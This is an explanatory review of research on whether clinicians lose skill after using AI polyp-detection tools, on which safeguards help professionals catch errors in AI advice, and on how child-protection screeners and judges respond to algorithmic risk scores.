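In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using a polyp-detection tool in late 2021. The centres were in a trial where the examination date determined whether the tool was on, so the same endoscopists kept working both with and without it. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience.

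The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies with the tool in place, to give the endoscopists time to get used to it.

| | Colonoscopies | Adenoma found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
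| Afterwards, tool off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, tool on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89).

The endoscopists seem to have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. They found about six advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers before and eight after, which is too few to show a change in either direction.

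The Hospitalist quotes Budzyń and Romańczyk as saying that the fall "points to a genuine change in behavior". They were more cautious a few months later, calling the study hypothesis-generating in their reply to letters about it.

### Did the tool cause the fall?

The study had no centres without the tool, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered the detection rate. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. The number of these examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

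Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggests this extra work could have tired or rushed doctors. That is possible, but the study counted only diagnostic colonoscopies. If these replaced screening colonoscopies, the total workload may have risen much less.

The change in patients is harder to dismiss. People from a waiting list may have fewer adenomas than those the centres saw earlier, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients in both periods. Budzyń and colleagues point out that the later group included more men, which should have raised the detection rate. But its patients were also slightly younger, which should have lowered it, and the analysis adjusted for age only by whether a patient was 60 or older. Zhou (2025), in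 *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study lacked data on how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the instrument, which might have shown whether they had started to rush.

The fall also varied greatly between centres. The later rates below follow from the published totals.

| Centre | Before | Afterwards, tool off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
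| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

UCSF CODEX's commentary *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* concludes that the best performers slipped the most. However, a centre with an unusually high rate over three months was probably helped by luck, so its rate was likely to fall anyway. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, known as *regression to the mean*. Without Centre 3, the overall fall would be 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Still, the rate fell at all four centres.

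With the tool on, the detection rate was 25.3%, no higher than before the tool arrived, although an earlier randomised trial had found that this device raises detection by about a fifth. If endoscopists had merely come to depend on the device's prompts, they should have done well when they had them. A change in patients would explain low rates both with and without the tool. So would endoscopists exposing the bowel wall less thoroughly, which the device cannot make up for.

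Budzyń and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same figures, suggesting that trials of these tools exaggerate the benefit because endoscopists in the comparison group have already lost skill by using AI on other patients. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether this had happened in each trial. Such a loss of skill cannot explain the gain at the US Veterans hospitals, because the control sites there had not received the devices.

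Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead. The difference matters to a hospital because an endoscopist who has started waiting for the tool's box to appear might recover quickly once she notices, while one who can no longer recognise a flat polyp would need retraining. Budzyń and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled less across the screen when a detection tool was on. This makes a change of habit plausible, but it doesn't show that the habit persists when the tool is off.

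### Three years in Japan

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. The centre had installed a detection tool in half its examination rooms, so its staff worked both with and without AI. The researchers matched 2,356 patients examined with the tool to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. For each group, they kept a running total that rose when endoscopists found adenomas more often than expected and fell when they found them less often.

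Without the tool, endoscopists who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% continued to improve, and the rest showed no significant change. Ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill, because everyone at the centre had access to the tool and endoscopists may improve over three years anyway. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), therefore overstates the findings when it calls them "robust evidence" that long-term use does not deskill endoscopists. The editorial also notes that developers of the tool were among the researchers.

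In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) note that, in the same data, examinations without the tool found more high-grade adenomas, and found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. They suggest that the tool draws endoscopists' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones.

Okumura's response, *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), gives the counts, which weaken the argument considerably.

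| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| High-grade adenomas | 72 (3.0%) | 79 (4.6%) |
| Invasive cancers | 16 (0.7%) | 31 (1.8%) |

These percentages fit only as shares of the growths found, roughly 2,400 with the tool and 1,700 without it. If they were shares of the 2,356 patients in each group, 79 would be 3.4%. A tool that finds many extra small polyps lowers the share that are dangerous, even if endoscopists find just as many dangerous ones. Per patient, the difference in high-grade adenomas almost disappears.

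The difference in cancers remains, and a difference that large would seldom arise by chance alone. But the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, and it is hard to see how boxes around small polyps would make an endoscopist overlook a tumour of that size. Okumura thinks the two groups of patients more likely differed in ways the matching did not capture. The dispute is about how people perform with the tool on, so we can learn little from it about the skill they keep without it.

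### Norwegian endoscopists after the tool was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the tool is taken away. Thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. Six were experienced, having already done more than 1,000 colonoscopies, and seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

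| | Before | With the tool | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's detection rate after the tool was removed differed significantly from its starting rate. For the experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times the starting odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The lower limit corresponds to a fall of about five percentage points, so the study does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

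The study could also have missed a loss of skill for other reasons. The tool did not help the experienced endoscopists, who may have paid it little attention and so had little chance to come to depend on it. The study also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas found did not change, which suggests that small growths made up much of what endoscopists missed there.

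Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two results. The Polish endoscopists worked without the tool on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any harm might therefore be temporary and fade after people stop using the tool. But most hospitals will keep their tools, so their staff would be closer to the Polish situation if a cyber-attack disabled the software, as the computer scientist Catherine Menon warns could happen in the Science Media Centre's collection.

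### Trainees who start with the tool

Trainees who have always had the tool may never acquire the skill that an experienced endoscopist can lose. Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov raised this concern in one of the letters about the Polish study. They fear that trainees will learn to look for the tool's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically for polyps.

The little evidence available does not support the fear that working with a tool erodes the skill needed to check it. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the later, independent work of six endoscopists and report better quality measures among those who had trained with a detection tool. With only six people, the difference could easily come from who happened to train with the tool.

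In Norway, the tool raised the inexperienced group's results, but they do not seem to have learned much from it. The group's rate was higher after the tool was removed than at the start, but three of the seven members, whose rates were low throughout, performed only 56 colonoscopies between them in that phase. After adjustment for who did the examinations, almost no improvement remained (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34).

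This is slightly worrying, because the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and one would expect inexperienced doctors to improve in that time. The tool might have held back their learning. But Pedersen and colleagues cite a study in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after the first 300 colonoscopies, so some of the seven may have had little left to learn. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a comparison group that trained without the tool. The study also included no true beginners, since each doctor had already done at least 100 colonoscopies.

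### Learning the tool's mistakes

People can also learn a tool's errors. In 2023 Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute asked volunteers to classify images of imaginary tissue samples. Some volunteers had help from an AI that consistently misclassified one kind of image. After the AI was removed, they still made its mistake more often than those who had worked alone. The participants were not clinicians and had only just learned the task, so the result is more relevant to trainees than to specialists.

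An endoscopist who becomes a little less observant may still catch some of what the tool misses. It could be worse for a hospital if she learns to ignore the same growths as the tool, because her check then adds nothing where it is most needed. Sessile serrated lesions, the flatter polyps that the Veterans' devices did not help to detect, are obvious candidates. Levartovsky and Kopylov want trainees to be taught specifically about them. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori agree that loss of skill might be greater for these lesions, but their detection rate did not include them.

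### Surveys measure worry

A quarter of endoscopists in the Veterans survey worried about over-reliance, so the concern is common among people who use the tool, but the survey doesn't show that any of them had become worse at finding polyps. Brooke Macnamara and colleagues argued in 2024 that people who work with AI may not notice their own skills fading, because their results with it remain good. If so, the amount of worry a survey finds may not match the amount of skill lost.

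### A trial that would settle it

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each endoscopist works for one period with the tool and one without it, in random order. But if an endoscopist loses skill in the first period and does not recover, the loss carries over into the second and makes the two periods look alike.

A better trial would randomly assign endoscopists to receive the tool immediately or a year later. Everyone would work without it on randomly chosen days, and researchers would compare the two groups' detection rates on those days. Both groups would face the same seasons, staff shortages and changes in screening policy, so researchers would not mistake the effects of these for a loss of skill. Some of the first group would then stop using the tool, to show whether any loss is permanent. Researchers would also need to record withdrawal times and the size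 of each polyp, and to study beginners separately.

The study would have to be large. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% would take about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group even if all endoscopists were equally good, and detecting a fall to 25% would take about 3,400. Because endoscopists differ widely, the study would need more colonoscopies than this, and dozens of endoscopists in each group.

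A trial that withholds these tools from patients for a year seems defensible as long as it is unknown whether they prevent cancers and deaths. The American Gastroenterological Association declined in 2025 to recommend for or against them because certainty on that question was very low. Some doctors may still object to withholding a useful tool.

### Scheduled work without the tool

Some clinicians do not want to wait for a trial. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. They see the Polish result as *skill reallocation*, in which doctors practise less of what the tool does well and pay more attention to other tasks, such as inspecting the whole bowel wall. That might be worthwhile, but the Polish researchers did not measure whether doctors inspected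 the bowel more thoroughly.

Airlines have faced the same problem for longer. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged them to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann later asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach manually in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. These results support regular practice, although the study did not randomly assign pilots to long-haul or short-haul routes.

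A smaller study of 16 pilots by Stephen Casner and colleagues suggests which skills to practise. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even those who seldom did it. With the automation off, they had more trouble keeping track of their position and recognising failed instruments. Checking an AI tool is probably more like those mental tasks than like steering.

However, switching the tool off now and then may not be enough to preserve skill. The Polish endoscopists still did 47% of their colonoscopies without AI after the tool arrived. If the tool caused the fall in their detection rate, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it. The Japanese endoscopists also alternated between working with and without AI and showed no decline, so the right amount of practice is unknown.

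The stronger reason to schedule sessions without the tool is that a hospital that uses it for every patient cannot measure how well its endoscopists perform unaided. Patients examined on days without the tool lose whatever benefit it offers. Testing endoscopists on recorded colonoscopies with known polyps would avoid that loss, but it would not show how well they steer the camera.

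## Which safeguards make professionals check better?

Safeguards seem to work best when they flag the specific cases where the AI's advice is doubtful. Heatmaps, general warnings and reminders of who is responsible have done less well. The evidence for flagging doubtful cases comes from small trials with language models, and there is little evidence that any safeguard helps professionals catch more of a narrow tool's errors in routine work.

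### Why distrust is not enough

A safeguard can change how people treat right advice as well as wrong advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) report figures for both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. In their study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone, and could change each answer after seeing one from a language-model system that cited its sources. In 219 of the 736 decisions, either the physician's first answer or the system's answer was right, but not both.

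| | System right, physician wrong at first | System wrong, physician right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the system | 110 errors corrected | 17 correct answers lost |
| Did not follow it | 61 errors kept | 31 correct answers kept |

If a stern warning had made these physicians half as likely to follow the system, they would have kept eight or nine of the 17 correct answers they lost, but missed 55 of the 110 corrections. The warning would have reduced over-reliance but made the physicians considerably less accurate.

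In this table, each percentage-point fall in how often people follow wrong advice adds 0.48 correct answers, and each point's fall in how often they follow right advice removes 1.71. If all errors matter equally, a safeguard is worth having only if it reduces the first rate by more than 3.6 times as many points as the second. This ratio is higher for more accurate tools. A useful safeguard must therefore help people tell right advice from wrong, and tests of safeguards should report both rates, which few do.

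### Explanations

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the largest test with a narrow tool in 2023, which Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In the experiment, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. The tool rated how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that had most influenced the tool.

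The researchers had deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high pneumonia score to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which are unrelated to pneumonia. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the clinicians' accuracy in each condition.

| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
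| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians scored 11.3 points lower with the biased models, and adding heatmaps recovered 2.2 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be biased against particular groups of patients, so some may not have known what to look for. But a heatmap would be a weak aid even for someone who did, because it shows only where the model's evidence is. The clinician still has to work out how that evidence led to the model's diagnosis and whether the diagnosis is right.

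Another narrow tool gave a similar result. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without the tool, 87.7% with its prediction and 88.5% when they also saw an explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, and the figures do not show separately how the neurosurgeons did when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

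Explanations can also do harm. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues had online workers judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from narrow text classifiers. Explanations made the workers more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, and the workers did no better with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

Explanations seem to help when they make checking easier. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, volunteers had to say which exit a path through a maze led to, and an AI suggested an answer. On hard mazes, highlighting the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance, because seeing whether a line crosses a wall is much easier than solving the maze. A medical equivalent might be a tool that reports that a lung nodule has grown and opens both scans at the right image, so that the radiologist can measure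 the nodule herself in seconds.

A language model can also write out its reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases with no AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. The ranges below cover outputs with correct and incorrect explanations.

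| GPT-4's output | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists followed it when right | Radiologists followed it when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% (first on the list) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians spot the model's errors, but their figures support this only when reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis about as often when they saw the reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. The advantage over a diagnosis alone therefore probably came from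 correct advice, including the one additional case in 20 that the model got right when it gave its reasoning. When the researchers kept only the cases where the model was equally accurate in every format, the advantage of reasoning was no longer significant.

Citations had a similar problem in Chanda's study. When physicians judged that at least one cited source supported the system's answer, they followed right advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% when they saw no support. But they also followed wrong advice more often, 65% of the time compared with 8%. Good and bad citations weren't randomly assigned, so physicians who already found an answer plausible may have read its sources generously. The figures for wrong advice also come from only 48 decisions. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a visible source as proof that someone has checked the answer.

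### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* means designing the task so that people have to think before they can rely on the advice. They might have to commit to an answer first, wait for the advice, or click to request it. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested all three designs with online volunteers who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but did not eliminate it. Participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, which could be a problem in a hospital where staff are expected to use the same design every day.

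Asking professionals to record their own judgement first can, like a stern warning, make them less likely to accept an AI's advice even when it is right. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested a narrow tool with 19 veterinary radiologists in 2022. Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders using a customised version of GPT-4. Seventy US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. One group saw the AI's opinion first. The other group worked out their own answers with conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then saw the AI's opinion and could revise their answers. Both groups could also see a summary of where they and the AI disagreed. The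 second group's initial answers served as the comparison without AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| AI second | 82% |
| AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both the AI-first and AI-second groups scored higher than the group using conventional resources. The overall difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the AI-second group on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

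Seeing the AI's advice second did not produce better results, partly because the AI was better than the physicians. A design that encourages people to keep their own answers will usually reduce accuracy when the advice is better. The researchers also planted no errors in the advice, so the trial was a weak test of the protection that deciding first is supposed to give. It was also too small to detect a difference of less than about 10 points in the overall score.

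The AI's second opinion was not fully independent either. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the model sometimes repeated them despite being told to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI went second, and 3% of the time when it went first. This problem should not affect most narrow tools. Software that scores a mammogram, for example, never receives the radiologist's opinion.

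Physicians took 688 seconds per case with the AI second and 631 with it first, a difference that could be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap was 92 seconds and statistically significant. A screening service that used the AI second could lose most of the time the tool might have saved, but it could count how often radiologists changed a wrong first answer to a right one after using the tool, and how often they did the reverse.

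### Confidence signals and reminders

A signal that varies from case to case could help a radiologist find the cases her tool gets wrong. Telling her that the tool is right 90% of the time may correct her overall level of trust in it, but does not help her find the errors.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of information together. The study randomly assigned 72 physicians to two groups, which assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements by three language models from different families.

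Qazi and colleagues report that the physicians who saw the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a safeguard can work when some of the advice is wrong. But the score covers all six cases, so by itself it does not show how much of the gain came from rejecting wrong advice rather than following right advice with more confidence. The trial also cannot show which of the two cues helped.

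The traffic light may work less well in practice than it did with planted errors. The researchers altered recommendations that other models could assess afresh, so those models had a good chance of noticing the errors. When a tool makes a real mistake on a hard case, the other models may make the same mistake and give it a green light. A hospital that wanted to use a second mammogram tool to check the first would need to measure how often both miss the same cancers.

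Even a good confidence signal works only if people act on it. Some of the pathologists who graded larynx biopsies accepted badly wrong predictions that their AI tool had labelled low-confidence.

### Responsibility

Another idea is that professionals will check more carefully if they know they are responsible for the outcome. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, with 96 physicians in China in four groups of 24. For each of ten written cases, the physicians gave a diagnosis, saw one from GPT-5.2 and could then revise their own. The groups differed in what they read about who was responsible for the result.

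| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Control, no statement | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally with the AI's developers | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| "Dynamic", with a reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Making physicians fully responsible had no detectable effect. Sharing responsibility equally made their calibration much worse, and possibly their accuracy too. The dynamic version raised accuracy by 12.5 points over the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

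Physicians who saw the dynamic reminder agreed with the AI and revised their answers more often than the control group did, so the reminder did not work by making them distrust the AI. The equal-responsibility group also agreed and revised more often than the control group, but had the lowest accuracy. If both results are real, the reminder must have helped physicians choose which advice to follow. Reporting results separately for right and wrong advice would have tested this, but Liu and Wu did not do so. They also did not measure time.

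The results need repeating before anyone relies on them. A 22-point difference is very large for two groups that saw the same cases with only a few sentences changed. The confidence gap of 0.04 is also surprisingly small. Each physician had only ten cases, so even a perfectly calibrated one would typically be off by about 0.1 by chance, unless she knew almost exactly which of her answers were wrong.

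A reminder that appears only when the professional and the tool disagree has the advantage of not interrupting most cases. But it doesn't help when both make the same mistake. Liu and Wu also warn that people may start to ignore it, as they do other alerts.

### Training

There is little evidence that courses on AI make professionals better at rejecting wrong advice. In Qazi's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong advice still misled trained physicians, but there was no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course helped. The nudge trial has the same limitation because, according to its registry entry, participants needed at least ten hours of similar instruction. The extra cues still helped them, so their training had left room for improvement.

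Practice with a tool's actual failures may improve checking more than instruction does. In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the others, though still not completely. The aid was narrow, but the participants were not clinicians and the sample was small. The equivalent in a hospital would be training radiologists on cancers that its own tool has missed.

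### Auditing overrides

An *override audit* tracks how often each professional rejects the tool's output and, ideally, who turned out to be right. The rejection rate is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether the rejections were correct. If two radiologists each review 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50, their rates are the same, but one could have rejected all the wrong outputs and the other only correct ones.

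| | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 40 | 10 | 20 |
| Second radiologist | 10 | 40 | 80 |

Both have an override rate of 5%, but the first removes more than half of the tool's errors and the second leaves more errors than the tool would have made alone. Auditors can tell them apart only by establishing the correct answer in each case.

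That is much harder for missed cancers than for false alarms. The service could ask a second radiologist to re-read a random sample of the all-clears without using the tool, but in the earlier mammogram example, re-reading 2,000 unflagged examinations would find only about one missed cancer.

An audit can also push staff towards accepting the tool's output if they have to justify only their overrides in writing. Asking them to briefly justify some randomly chosen acceptances as well would reduce that imbalance, though it would take a little more time.

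### Seeded test cases

Seeding makes up for the rarity of missed cancers by adding known ones to the radiologist's worklist. A screening service would take old mammograms with confirmed cancers that its tool fails to flag, mix them with the ordinary cases, and tell the radiologist immediately after each one whether she had caught the cancer. The software would have to remove the test cases before anyone sent a recall letter.

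Airport security uses this method. Software adds images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags, records whether the screener notices them and gives immediate feedback. There is also laboratory evidence that the method could reduce misses. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people were less likely to miss rare targets after short bursts of searching with feedback in which targets were common.

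Adding one test case for every 200 real examinations increases the reading workload by only 0.5%. A radiologist who reads 10,000 unflagged mammograms a year would then see 50 test cancers, compared with about six real ones that the tool had missed. If she caught 30 of the 50, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That range is too wide to rank individuals, but the department could estimate its overall rate to within about three percentage points by pooling the results of 20 radiologists.

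The test set should also include healthy women whom the tool wrongly flags and cancers that it correctly flags. If the tool were wrong in every test case, radiologists would learn to distrust it, and the harm from rejecting its correct advice could outweigh the benefit of catching its errors.

No clinical trial seems to have tested whether seeded cases make professionals better at catching a narrow tool's errors. A screening service could run one fairly cheaply by giving seeded cases with feedback to a randomly chosen half of its radiologists. After six months, it would give all the radiologists the same hidden test cases and compare how the two groups handled the tool's right and wrong outputs.

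## Does the same hold for judges, social workers and lawyers?

Judges, social workers and lawyers also accept some of a tool's errors and reject some of its good advice, but it is often harder to tell which they have done. While a biopsy shows whether a radiologist was right to recall a woman, there is no test for whether a social worker was right to investigate a family, partly because the investigation may change what happens to the child.

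Judges see outcomes for only some of the people they decide about. For example, a court can find out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases him beforehand. A tool trained on court records has the same gap in its data.

Many of these decisions also depend on values. Two judges who agree that a 19-year-old has a 40% chance of reoffending may disagree about his sentence, because one of them thinks his youth makes him less to blame. The person affected may also have a right to reasons. A mother would find it harder to respond to a tool's score of 19 than to the claim that her son missed 30 days of school.

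### How Allegheny County scores a referral

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, receives hundreds of reports of suspected child maltreatment every week. State law requires the county to investigate reports that allege abuse. For the rest, which mostly allege neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor reviews the recommendation. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help with these decisions.

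*Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Services* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2022) describes how the tool works. The screener reads the referral and the family's records, then runs the tool. For each child in the household, the tool uses data on past contact with child welfare, the courts, the jail and other county services to estimate the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years. It converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20 and displays only the highest score in the household.

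If the score is above 17 and a child is 16 or younger, the screener sees a high-risk notice instead of a number. The default is then to investigate, and a screener who disagrees needs a supervisor's explicit approval. For some families with low scores and no young children, the tool recommends against investigating, but the screener can overrule that without special approval. The investigators who visit the family do not see the score.

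Removal from the home is a proxy for serious harm, but officials decide which children to remove. If they removed Black children more readily than white children in the same circumstances, a model trained on those removals would learn to score Black children as higher risk.

### What screeners did with faulty scores

A software fault created a test that would have been unethical to set up deliberately. During the tool's first 17 months, database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so some families' scores were based on incomplete histories. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that screeners should have seen and compared them with the scores displayed. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some families lacked a high-risk flag they should have had, and others had one by mistake.

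| What the screener saw | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| High-risk flag, whether correct or not | 66% |
| High-risk flag shown by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15, all other cases | About 30% |

The 66% includes the mistaken flags, so screeners must have followed correct flags slightly more often than that. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the families who should have had a flag, up from 58%, so they did not simply ignore it.

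Screeners were good at disregarding scores that were too low. When a family should have been flagged, screeners chose to investigate about as often however low the displayed score was. Their suspicions also seem to have been justified, because among investigated families with a score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

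Screeners did less well with scores that were too high. Over half of the mistaken flags led to an investigation, although some of those families were probably just below the threshold and worth investigating anyway. Lower down the scale, screeners investigated families with inflated scores about as often as those with correct ones. The pathologists who graded larynx biopsies had the opposite problem, catching the model's false alarms more reliably than its misses. Screeners may have found low scores easier to catch because the fault tended to erase a family's history. A screener who could see several earlier referrals had grounds to distrust a low score, but there may have been nothing in the records to contradict a high one.

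De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the resistance mainly to the information screeners had besides the score. They knew what the caller had said and could open the county's records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were not. They had also learned to interpret those records before the tool existed, an advantage that newer staff may lack. The tool did not explain its scores. An explanation might have helped screeners notice the fault, or it might have persuaded them that they did not need to open the records.

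This is encouraging evidence about data errors, but it shows little about errors in the model itself. The researchers judged screeners' decisions against the score the model would have given with correct data, so if the model overrates the risk in poor families, a screener who agreed with it would have counted as right. Relying on the call and the records would also have brought screeners' decisions closer to the corrected scores, even if they never noticed that a score was wrong.

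### Overrides and racial gaps

Two analyses of the Allegheny tool reached findings about race that seem contradictory but can both be right, because they made different comparisons. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*, compared screeners with the tool alone and found that the tool deciding alone would have produced a larger racial gap than the screeners did. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared screeners before and after they had the tool and found that introducing it reduced a racial gap.

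The reduction was mostly among the families with the highest scores. Before the tool was introduced, referrals in this group were 9.8 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation if they involved a Black child, and the tool removed nearly all of that gap. It seems to have done so mainly by increasing investigations of white families. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether those investigations helped the children. Across all referrals, the tool's effect on the racial gap in investigations was not statistically significant. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool.

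*Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, also found that giving workers a score reduced racial gaps, this time in investigations of low-risk children. The estimates were imprecise.

Workers elsewhere seem to treat scores much as the Allegheny screeners did. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman and three colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded those in between. When they disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they seldom changed their decision. The transcripts don't show whether the scores or the caseworkers were right. Lack of context is a real weakness of these tools, but caseworkers could also use it as an excuse to dismiss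 any score they disliked.

Allegheny County still uses the tool. The county Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes it as supporting professional judgement, not replacing it. *The Number That Knocks* (2026), from the advocacy newsletter PMC Intelligence Desk, reports that a federal inquiry into possible disability discrimination by the tool has been open since 2022 with no public findings.

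### Judges with risk scores

Virginia gave judges risk scores for people convicted of felonies and told them explicitly that the scores were meant to lower the prison population. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found no detectable improvement in public safety or fall in incarceration.

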